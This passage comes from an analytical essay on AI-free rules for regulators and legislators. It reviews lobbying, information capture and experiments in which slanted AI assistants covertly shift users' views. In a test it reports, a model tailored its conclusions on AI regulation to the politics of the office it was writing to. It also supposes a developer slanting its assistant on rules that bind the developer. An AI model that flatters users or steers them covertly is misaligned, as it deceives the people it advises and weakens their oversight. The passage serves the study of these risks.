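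Wagner calls the missing limits "filter failure" and the result "information capture". A company sends an agency long technical comments, follows them with letters, calls and meetings, and can sue if the agency overlooks something. Public interest groups have to read the same material to answer it. As the record grows, taking part costs them more, and the issues become harder to explain to donors. Some groups drop out. The agency's staff then have no opponent to point out which of the company's claims are weak or irrelevant, and nearly all threats to sue come from the company's side.

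An agency can lose control this way even if its staff are honest and determined and the company never meant to overwhelm anyone. Wagner adds that staff with a deadline may be relieved to let industry write a rule, because the rule will be finished sooner. Her main examples are pollution rules, which are technical and give the public few vivid stories to follow.

AI changes the cost of both producing and reading a record. Suppose a public interest group must read a 10,000-page record, and its lawyer reads 20 pages an hour at $100 an hour. That takes 500 hours and costs $50,000. If AI cuts the time by three-quarters, the cost falls to $12,500 and the group may stay involved. If industry uses AI to file 40,000 pages instead, the group's cost returns to $50,000 even with AI. An agency employee reading at the same pace without AI would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

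Opposing groups' use of AI matters as much here as the agency's. In Wagner's account, opponents do much of the filtering, and a rule against officials using AI does not bind them. An agency that doesn't use AI could therefore still benefit if small groups used it to find the weak points in a company's filing. The agency would still have to understand both sides, with less time for each page than before.

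### Model bills and copied text

Evidence that thin staffing leads legislators to borrow from outside groups comes mainly from US state legislatures, which differ greatly in how much help their members have. Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* uses two new datasets of bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a policy group that promotes pro-business legislation. According to LSE's summary (2014), leaked internal documents identified the states that enacted ALEC bills in 1995 and the legislators who wrote and sponsored them.

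Hertel-Fernandez found strong support for the idea that lawmakers rely on business proposals when they lack the time and resources to develop their own, especially if they also sympathise with business. The role of sympathy fits the subsidy theory well. Lawmakers who are short of staff need a draft, and they find a business group's draft acceptable when they share its views.

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) measured copying more broadly in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*. They collected the text of bills on 12 policies that spread across the 50 states between 1982 and 2014, and compared each bill with those of states that had acted earlier. Their measure, cosine similarity, compares the word counts of two texts. A score of 1 means the texts use the same words in the same proportions.

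For example, a text that uses "school" three times and "bullying" four times has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5. A text with "school" four times and "bullying" three times scores (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96 against it. One with "school" three times and "penalty" four times scores 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36. Two bills on the same subject share many words anyway, so researchers learn more from comparing scores than from any single score.

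Less professional legislatures copied more, and Hansen and colleagues said the most likely reason was a lack of money for staff. But they measured copying from other states, not from lobbyists. Copying a law that another state has already tried can be a sensible way to save time.

A legislature that copies its neighbour's law may pass on a lobbyist's framing without meeting the lobbyist, because the neighbour's text may itself have come from an advocate. Jansa and Garrett traced state laws on two issues and found that legislators tended to start from interest groups' model bills instead of other states' experiments (LSE summary, 2015).

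Copying seems to make laws less effective. Jansa told Route Fifty, for its article *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), that more copying was associated with about a 12% reduction in a policy's success, in research that drew on organ donor registrations. If a law written for local conditions would have added 1,000 donors, a heavily copied one would add about 880. Most of the benefit remains, as Jansa pointed out, and a legislature that would otherwise have passed nothing is better off copying.

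*Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2021) examined 18 policies from 1983 to 2014 and also found that well-resourced legislatures rewrote borrowed bills more on average. For complex policies, however, poorly resourced legislatures rewrote borrowed bills about as much as well-resourced ones did. Legislatures with little help may save their effort for the bills that most need it. The finding on complex policies counts against critics of AI-free rules, who worry most about complex legislation, although a rewritten bill can keep the original's definition of the problem.

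### Correlation, staff cuts and term limits

These state studies report correlations. Legislatures with few staff also tend to differ from others in wealth, session length and how friendly their members are to business, and statistical controls can account only for the differences that researchers measure. Hall and Deardorff, like Wagner, explain how dependence might arise but do not estimate how much of it a shortage of staff causes.

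A sudden staff cut is closer to an experiment, but the fall in congressional committee staff in the 1990s coincided with a change of party control in the House and the end of conceptual markups. The fall in staff therefore may not explain why more tax proposals then came from outside groups.

Term limits could provide a cleaner test, because they force out experienced legislators on a date set in advance. Suppose the share of bills containing copied text rose from 30% to 40% in states with new limits, and from 30% to 34% elsewhere over the same years. The estimated effect of the limits would be the difference between the two increases, 6 percentage points. This estimate assumes that copying would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. It would also measure the effect of lost experience, which AI might not replace.

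The House had an unusually good opportunity to study AI's effect on this reliance when it bought its Copilot licences. If it had assigned them to offices by lottery, researchers could have compared how much text offices with and without licences took from lobbyists' drafts.

### The evidence that commenters give AI regulators

If companies were overwhelming AI regulators with technical material, public comments should show it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). They gathered 40 proposals and requests for information on AI from 10 federal agencies, all of which had led to some government response. After removing duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and other unsuitable files, they had 2,664 comments. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers checked its output against 101 documents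 they had labelled by hand.

Business comments contained fewer citations than those from most other organisations. A business comment of typical length had about four, compared with nearly seven in a trade association comment of the same length and more than nine in one from a university or civil society group. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses mostly cited websites, while trade associations relied more on laws and government documents. A company can therefore leave the legal argument to its trade association and send a simpler comment in its own name.

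The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than others did, but they found no reliable difference between types of organisation. Just 38 commenters, or 5% of those in the analysis, produced 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade groups. So an official checking whether a comment relies on independent evidence will learn more from its reference list than from the type of organisation that sent it.

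Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for information capture. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but their method leaves out some of what Wagner described. They compared comments of equal length, while capture works partly through length. They kept only the first attachment of each submission because the others were mostly duplicates, articles and reports, yet an agency may have to read those reports. Comments also don't include meetings and phone calls. A developer's statement about its own product needs no citation, even though it may be what a regulator most depends on.

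The study does not measure what regulators did with the evidence, and the other research it reviews has mixed findings. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to show a court they considered it, so a long discussion of a company's argument in a final rule does not mean the company got what it wanted.

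### Who lobbies on AI

Lobbying records show which interests have the most people available to supply memos. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted these people in *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation. They searched federal disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles.

| Federal lobbying on AI issues | 2022 | 2025 |
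|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Organisations they represented | 304 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 |

The last row counts each lobbyist once per client. In 2025, the client was a company or corporate trade group in 82% of these lobbyist-client pairs, and a union, university, advocacy organisation or other non-corporate client in the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

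These numbers overstate how much lobbying is mainly about AI, because one mention in a year is enough to count. OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics, counted more narrowly and found 774 organisations in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*. Public Citizen's wider search terms probably explain part of the difference.

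AI developers are also spending more. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026. The companies' own filings total $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which attributes the difference to accounting methods. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

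PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. With third-quarter filings included, their nine-month totals were $5.64 million and $3.75 million. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, which Truthout lists among the groups working on AI governance, spent $50,000 on lobbying in all of 2025, enough to pay for one reading of the 10,000-page record in the earlier example.

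Companies want different things from AI policy. Hospitals, media companies, banks and manufacturers lobby on it too, and a newspaper publisher may oppose a developer on copyright as firmly as any advocacy group. Wagner suggests setting such rivals against each other so that each exposes the weak points in the other's material. This helps least where companies agree, for example in wanting light reporting requirements.

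The lobbying figures also don't show how much these lobbyists use AI. They are evidence of an imbalance in people and money, which existed before chatbots and would remain even if every overseer started using one.

### Whether AI would replace the lobbyist's memo

AI can replace some kinds of lobbyist help better than others. A chatbot can explain a technical term, compare laws in several states or draft a speech, which covers much of the analysis and labour that lobbyists typically provide. It cannot identify which senators are privately wavering unless someone gives it that information. It also cannot supply a company's unpublished test results. In McCarty's model, the agency depends on the firm for this kind of private fact.

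Lobbyists also have a reason to be truthful, since a lie can ruin their careers on Capitol Hill, as Hall and Deardorff note. They add that a group's past testimony and reports usually make its interests plain. An aide who reads a gas company's memo knows whose interests it serves, but a chatbot's answer doesn't show whose interests it favors, and its slant may be harder to detect.

Overseers might also use AI to get through more memos. Suppose an official has 10 hours a week for outside material, each memo takes an hour, and AI halves that time. The official could read the same 10 memos in 5 hours and spend the other 5 on independent research, or read 20 memos. If memos arrived in the same proportions as the lobbying pairs, about 16 of the 20 would come from corporate interests.

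Reading more can expose officials to a wider range of groups. Officials who have time for only 10 memos may begin with those from groups they know, which are often the largest. The next 10 could include one from a union or a patients' group that they would otherwise never read. If the extra memos all come from the same industry, though, officials become better informed about only one side. AI gives overseers time they could use to rely less on lobbyists, but the studies of staffing do not show whether they would use it that way.

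### Two days to assess 300 pages

In a hypothetical case, an agency proposes that AI developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. One developer objects in a 300-page submission, and an official has two working days to assess it. The submission treats false alarms as the problem and compares two deadlines, 72 hours and 30 days. It doesn't mention a third option, a brief early warning followed by a full report. It describes 40 past incidents, 34 of which proved harmless, but the developer chose them and may have left out others.

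Without AI, reading every page at three minutes each would take 15 hours. The official instead spends 4 hours reading the 20-page executive summary and the 60 pages it refers to, and sets aside another 4 for writing. That leaves 8 hours for checking. The developer's framing affects the review from the start, because its summary determines which pages the official reads. The official may spend all 8 hours checking whether the 34 incidents were really harmless and never ask whether 72 hours and 30 days are the only choices.

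Now suppose the official asks a chatbot to summarise the submission. The summary covers all 300 pages and mentions a table on page 212 showing that the developer took nine days to recognise one of the six serious incidents. This is important, and the executive summary left it out. But because the submission is one-sided, even an accurate summary of it still describes the problem as false alarms and offers two deadlines. The official may finish early and start on the next company's submission, which could frame the issue in the same way.

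The result changes if the official spends the first hour without the submission, listing what incident reports are for, what forms a reporting rule could take and which facts would decide between them. The official can then ask the chatbot to find where the submission answers each question, with page numbers, and check those pages. The chatbot finds nothing about an early warning, so the official can see that the submission leaves it out. The chatbot's suggestions can still influence how the official frames the issue if the official uses it to write the list, and so can the developer's choice of 40 incidents.

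An official who works without AI can write the same list of questions in an hour, and doing so would probably limit the influence of the developer's framing more than a better summary would. Finding the answers is slower, because a keyword search works only if the developer used the expected words, and the official might miss the table on page 212. Reading the submission, with or without AI, will not reveal incidents that the developer left out, so the agency has to demand the full incident log.

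## What working without AI protects

An official who lists the questions before opening a developer's submission forms a view of the problem before anyone else can shape it. Defenders of AI-free rules want the same protection from chatbots. Their strongest argument is that a chatbot could get every fact right and still lead officials, without their noticing, to conclusions they would not otherwise have reached.

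An overseer judges independently if it bases its conclusions on evidence and reasons that it has weighed by its own standards. A rough test is whether an adviser with a different leaning would have changed the conclusion. Suppose an aide drafts a memo with a chatbot and recommends age checks for social media. If a chatbot with the opposite leaning, working from the same facts, would have led the aide to oppose age checks, then the chatbot's leaning determined the recommendation. Independent judgment can be wrong, and an aide who changes position because of new evidence is still judging independently.

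AI could threaten the aide's independence in four ways:

- It could shift the aide's opinion of age checks.
- It could set the list of ideas the aide considers, for example by suggesting three kinds of age check and never mentioning limits on addictive design.
- The aide could defer to its answer without checking it.
- The aide could gradually lose the skill to write such a memo without it.

### Shifted opinions

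Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) report an early experiment on this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, several from the same team, ran two more experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone. Others could press a key to accept AI suggestions of about 24 words, which the researchers had slanted in favour of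 the tests. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without it.

People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested text shifted toward that position. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the result.

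In the second experiment, researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the views of those without one did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the slant beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help considered its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

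The failed warnings are a problem for legislatures, which usually rely on telling staff to be careful. But the researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the shift may have faded within weeks. It is also unknown whether repeated use would make it larger.

An aide can also encounter AI without opening a chatbot, because search engines show AI summaries with their results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to around the 60th percentile.

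Summaries that stressed harms also shifted support for related policies by nearly as much, while those that stressed benefits had no reliable effect on it. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but it did not change policy support more. An AI-free rule that covers chatbots but not search engines would therefore leave overseers exposed to some of this influence.

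### The list of ideas

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how suggestions change the process of writing. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's session with a slanted assistant, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment on social media.

Writers normally start by searching their own memory for ideas. In these sessions, an AI suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, and many writers stopped thinking up ideas and started deciding whether they agreed with the AI's. They kept suggestions that seemed roughly right and added their own examples. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, though they couldn't choose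 which ideas the AI offered.

If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high. For example, if 20% of people would mention loneliness without a suggestion, their odds are 1 to 4, and quadrupling them gives 1 to 1, or 50%. In text that people wrote entirely themselves, the odds were only 1.65 times as high, which would raise the 20% to 29%. Rejected suggestions could also matter. One participant disliked a suggestion and wrote about the same topic to argue against it.

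These odds probably overstate the AI's influence. The assistant responded to what people were typing, so someone already writing about loneliness was more likely to see a suggestion about it. Random assignment gives firmer evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. Writers took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner.

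Bhat and colleagues caution that they studied an unusually strong case, with an opinionated model and frequent suggestions in the text itself. A chatbot that answers only when asked interrupts less, but some officials ask chatbots for ideas directly. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He said he asks for two or three more ideas, reflects on them and repeats this four or five times. For *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an analysis for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh (2026) asked the ministry for Wildberger's prompts. It replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

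A minister who asks a chatbot for more ideas may well get a longer list than he would have written alone, but he risks treating that list as complete. In its guidelines *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, AlgorithmWatch therefore asks officials to take extra care whenever a chatbot's choice of material could affect their goals, the interests they put first or the options they consider.

### Deference to advice

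Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have tested officials more for this bias than for shifts in opinion, and some of the results are reassuring.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that gave people a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments involved 605 and 904 citizens, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. None of them found that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. The source of the advice made no clear difference, but this doesn't show that people resist bad advice.

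The second experiment did find a different bias. Citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about ethnic groups, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. Civil servants were not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert. Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that took nationality into account when assessing childcare benefits, and had discriminated against minorities.

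Dutch police officers were selective in another way, trusting and following an AI system's recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgment. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 officers to help seal off the area around a crime, using a mock AI system that predicted escape routes. Explaining the recommendations did not make officers trust them more. Officers like these are unlikely to follow a faulty tool against their own judgment, but a tool that repeats their mistakes could make them more confident in those mistakes.

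People deferred much more when they didn't know the answer. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers planted errors so that the chatbot was right between 53% and 100% of the time, depending on the participant.

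The best chatbots raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But on questions that most caseworkers could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers also couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero.

Deference to the chatbot is hard to condemn outright. On the 35 questions where the researchers tested both right and wrong suggestions, a right one raised accuracy by about 35 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 18. If the chatbot is right with probability p, it helps on average when 35p is greater than 18(1 − p), or when p is above about 34%. Even a fairly poor chatbot would therefore have made the caseworkers more accurate, though they would have lost much of their ability to judge its answers. A benefits office might accept that when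 its questions have known right answers. An overseer choosing between two policies often has no known right answer, so it can't assume that following the tool more often would improve its decisions.

Judges also often override algorithms, but this helps only when they use the facts of a case better than the algorithm does. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of research on AI in courts, describes one study in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations on pretrial release 70% of the time. In another study, of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of additional details of the case. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

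Carefully reviewing an AI tool's work can prevent some harm. In *Fault Lines (2026)*, a study of AI in British public services, an interviewee described a social worker who used Copilot to summarise a care assessment. The summary contained something completely different from the original. The social worker could catch the error because she knew the case, but if she had not read the summary, the person might have received the wrong care plan.

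### Fading skills

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by using AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI during colonoscopies to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

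That is six fewer patients in every hundred, although the true drop could have been from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so the doctors may not have become worse. The patients examined without AI in the later period might have differed from the earlier ones, or doctors might have had less time for each. The result justifies concern about officials, but it can't show how fast a lawyer's drafting would deteriorate, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a different skill from noticing that a definition leaves someone out.

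People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial for Anthropic in which 52 software developers had to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. This may be the more serious problem for the House drafting office, which has many new attorneys to train. A newcomer who always starts from a finished draft gets little practice in asking a client whether a subsidy should be a credit or a grant.

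Lost skills make deference worse, because someone who can no longer write a clause will also struggle to check one. Lost skills also leave an office vulnerable if its tool disappears. Redbox, a chatbot for British civil servants, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, and by October the government was winding it down, as Marsh recounts. Those users could move to another AI tool, Copilot, but they had no guarantee that it would suit their work as well.

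### Whom the researchers tested

| Threat | Study | Participants | What the researchers planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted opinions | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | 2,582 members of the public | Slanted suggestions |
| Shifted opinions | Xu and colleagues | 2,004 members of the public | Slanted summaries |
| List of ideas | Bhat and colleagues | Members of the public, in 1,291 logged sessions and 19 interviews | Slanted suggestions |
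| Deference | Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 1,509 citizens and 1,345 civil servants | Advice that contradicted other evidence |
| Deference | Selten and colleagues | 124 police officers | Some advice that clashed with officers' judgment |
| Deference | Gosciak and colleagues | 125 nonprofit caseworkers | Wrong answers |
| Fading skills | Budzyń and colleagues | Doctors at four centres | Nothing |

None of the experiments on opinions or ideas tested overseers, and none of the experiments on officials had them write about policy with a chatbot. Legislative aides might resist a slanted assistant better than the public because they know more about the subject and have a party line to follow. But they might resist it less because they often write on deadline about subjects they have no opinion on. In the search experiment, people who knew less about a topic were easier to persuade with summaries that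 stressed benefits, but this pattern did not hold for attitudes when summaries stressed harms.

Planting a bias is a sensible way to test whether people would notice one, but it doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots are biased, or in which direction. The experiments support only the claim that if an assistant leans one way, many of its users will follow without realising it.

### When the supplier has a stake in the rule

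When a committee writes rules for AI, the company that supplies its AI assistant may have to obey them. That gives the company a stake it would be unlikely to have in, say, inheritance law reform. The committee's staff may have the assistant open all day, which could give the company more opportunity to influence them than a lobbyist gets in a meeting.

A company could deliberately train its assistant to favour it, which would be a scandal if anyone found out. The same bias could also arise by accident. A developer's staff may sincerely believe that strict licensing would slow useful research, and may rate answers that agree as more balanced. The model would then learn the company's assumptions without anybody intending to influence a law. The experiments here show that users would be bad at noticing such a bias, though none shows that a developer has slanted its chatbot on AI regulation.

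Disclosure, the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, may not work well here. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of right choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. It was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's product and disclosed the bank's interest. An aide who knows that a developer dislikes a bill could likewise be persuaded by the developer's chatbot to oppose it.

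A chatbot may also give overseers answers that fit the views they already hold. Marsh reports small tests in which a policy analyst asked a model to draft replies to emails from two German politicians' offices, both asking which position on AI regulation the evidence supported. The model concluded, with medium confidence each time, that the evidence favoured strong rules when replying to an office of the centre-left SPD that had said it supported strong regulation, and caution when replying to the office of the centre-right Friedrich Merz, which had expressed worry about burdens on business.

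This didn't happen in every test, and the emails differed in their arguments as well as their senders. Still, an answer that changes with the recipient's politics is useless as a check on that recipient's thinking. This tendency also complicates the worry that an assistant will favor its developer, because an assistant that flatters its users might support a strict regulator against the company that made it.

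Buying from another supplier only partly helps, because a law on the most capable AI systems would probably cover most of the companies that make good assistants. Some governments build their own tools but use a developer's model inside them. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on Meta's Llama, and Redbox used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Running an open model on government computers stops the developer from changing the model later, but doesn't remove leanings it already has. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services (2026)* warns that restrictive contracts can keep staff from learning how a model works, and that private interests may enter public decisions when staff rely on the model too much.

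The case for working without AI is therefore stronger for AI regulation than for most other subjects. It is strongest for choices that affect all developers alike, such as who should be liable when a chatbot causes harm. When developers are divided, as they are over whether companies must release their models openly, an overseer has at least some chance of finding suppliers with opposing interests.

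### Models that help write their own standards

The people who set an AI system's values face a similar conflict. Companies publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and they train and test the models against those documents. If the people writing them consult a model, its output helps shape the standard used to judge its successors and perhaps the model itself.

Anthropic openly credits several Claude models with giving feedback on drafts of the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 and, in many cases, supplying first-draft text. OpenAI has used a model to interpret its own standard, the Model Spec. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and compared their preferences with the spec, using one of its reasoning models to rank answers according to it. How the model interprets the spec can also affect which disagreements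 with the public the company sees.

A model's leaning could enter the standard and go unnoticed. Suppose that the authors, working alone, would set some value, such as how readily a model should refuse risky requests, at 0 on a scale. Training is imperfect and always leaves the model 10 points above its standard, so the first model ends up at 10. The authors consult it while revising the document and give its view a weight of 30%, so the new standard is 3. Training adds 10 again, and the next model ends up at 13, which is still only 10 points above its standard.

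| Generation | Standard | Model | Gap that a test finds | Distance from the authors' own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Eventually | 4.3 | 14.3 | 10 | 14.3 |

Every test against the document shows the same gap of 10, even as the model moves further from what the authors originally wanted. The model settles 10 ÷ (1 − w) away from that original goal, where w is the weight the authors give its view. It would settle 50 away at a weight of 80%, and would keep drifting at 100%.

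The calculation assumes that the authors' own view stays at 0, but the model might change that view too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with the AI also made them more biased. Authors similarly influenced might sincerely describe the model's leaning as their own view, and nobody would see a reason to correct it.

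There are still good reasons to consult a model. A document meant to guide a model is more useful if the model understands it, and asking the model is a quick way to find sentences it misreads. A model can also search hundreds of pages for contradictions, which people can then confirm. It might also persuade the authors with a good argument, which would improve the standard rather than cause it to drift, but the calculation treats every influence as an error.

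How much a model influences Anthropic's authors depends largely on what they ask it to do. If they use it to find passages that contradict each other, they still have to decide which one to keep. If they have it draft a passage on when honesty should give way to kindness, the draft already contains an answer, and they may react to it much as the writers in the social media experiment reacted to suggestions. The authors could revise or reject any first draft, but the writers in that experiment also felt free to reject suggestions and still adopted ideas from them.

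An AI-free rule would only partly break this loop. Authors who avoid chatbots while writing have probably used them for years, and they still read text that other people wrote with AI. The company may also use models to grade other models against the finished document, in which case the grading model's output determines what the document's words mean in practice.

### Human advisers have leanings too

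An overseer who works without AI still takes advice from staff, colleagues and lobbyists, all of whom have opinions and choose which ideas to mention. Everyone in government takes advice, so independence can't mean taking none. Relying on people can also have some of the same effects as relying on AI. A legislator can lose drafting skills by relying on a talented aide, and Dutch civil servants followed a human expert's advice about as readily as an algorithm's.

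AI may reduce some human biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support (2026)* tested models for biases that could affect judges and found them modestly less biased than humans. But the models were more prone than humans to see victims as more moral, and they differed considerably from each other. The study concludes that they aren't ready to assist judges.

One weakness of the comparison with human advisers is that a chatbot may be more persuasive, which would make its leaning matter more. In the index fund experiment, people whom the researchers paid to promote a fund influenced choices, but significantly less than the chatbot did. However, those people were strangers giving financial advice, and a trusted chief of staff may have far more influence than either they or the chatbot had.

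A legislature employs hundreds of aides with different leanings, which partly cancel out when members debate and vote. If most offices use the same chatbot, its leaning pushes them all the same way, and members may mistake their agreement for a sign that the evidence is clear. This danger grows as more offices use the chatbot, so a single office can't remove it by being careful.

### Measuring a tool's leanings and comparing tools

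Unlike an aide, a chatbot can answer the same question a thousand times with one detail changed, which makes some of its leanings easy to find. In a test Marsh describes, a model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt named a Swiss university institute as the source, and at 0.58 when it named a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. A person might have rated the argument higher when it came from the foundation, since an argument that convinces an opponent may be especially good.

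Governments can run such checks on their own use. According to the OECD's *Behavioural science*, the British Cabinet Office built a toolkit for finding hidden risks in how people work with AI. The office tried the toolkit with 6,000 government staff who used tools such as ChatGPT and found biased messaging, among other problems.

Testing has limits, though. Changing a name shows that a model is inconsistent, but it doesn't show what a neutral answer on AI liability would be, because people disagree about that. Outsiders rarely know what officials ask chatbots. The British government released seven of a former technology secretary's ChatGPT prompts after a request by New Scientist, then rejected broader requests as "vexatious". An office also has to repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

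It is also easier to find a slant in an AI's writing than to remove it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without planting any bias. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. The AI wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the person could edit. Separate readers judged both versions without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident when they had AI help.

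Writers changed the AI's text in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own in 63%, yet most said they would not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. Warning them that it does so had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred its text. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably reduce the exaggeration either. Training a second model to help select less distorted versions worked better, but people liked the results less. If an office offers its staff a more faithful tool, they may therefore still prefer one that exaggerates their views.

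Overseers can also put the same question to several models. This works where the models differ, as they did on the biases relevant to judges. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl et al.) found that models from different parts of the world assess political figures differently, so a Chinese model might reveal an assumption that several American ones share.

Comparing several models would not have helped with the distortions that Röttger and colleagues measured. All three models changed readers' impressions significantly and in the same direction on 18 of 20 numerical scales, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any scale. The average distortion was also nearly the same for each model, between 8.6 and 8.8 points. An aide who compared the three would have seen them agree and might therefore have trusted them more.

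The value of a second or third tool depends on how closely the tools' errors match. If each tool is typically off by 10 points and the errors are unrelated, averaging three tools reduces the typical error to 10 ÷ √3, or about 5.8 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the typical error is still about 9.3 points, so three subscriptions would provide hardly more protection than one.

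When an office compares the output of several models, adding a memo that someone wrote without AI can expose a bias that all the models share. The office needs people who can still write such a memo and who do so before they see what the models suggest.

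## Facing AI-written persuasion without AI

AI can influence overseers second-hand even if they don't use it. A memo that an aide writes without AI can still contain a chatbot's ideas, because the aide may have picked them up from a submission, a colleague's notes or a search page. An AI-free rule controls how an office produces its own text but has little effect on the text it receives.

### How AI reaches an overseer who avoids it

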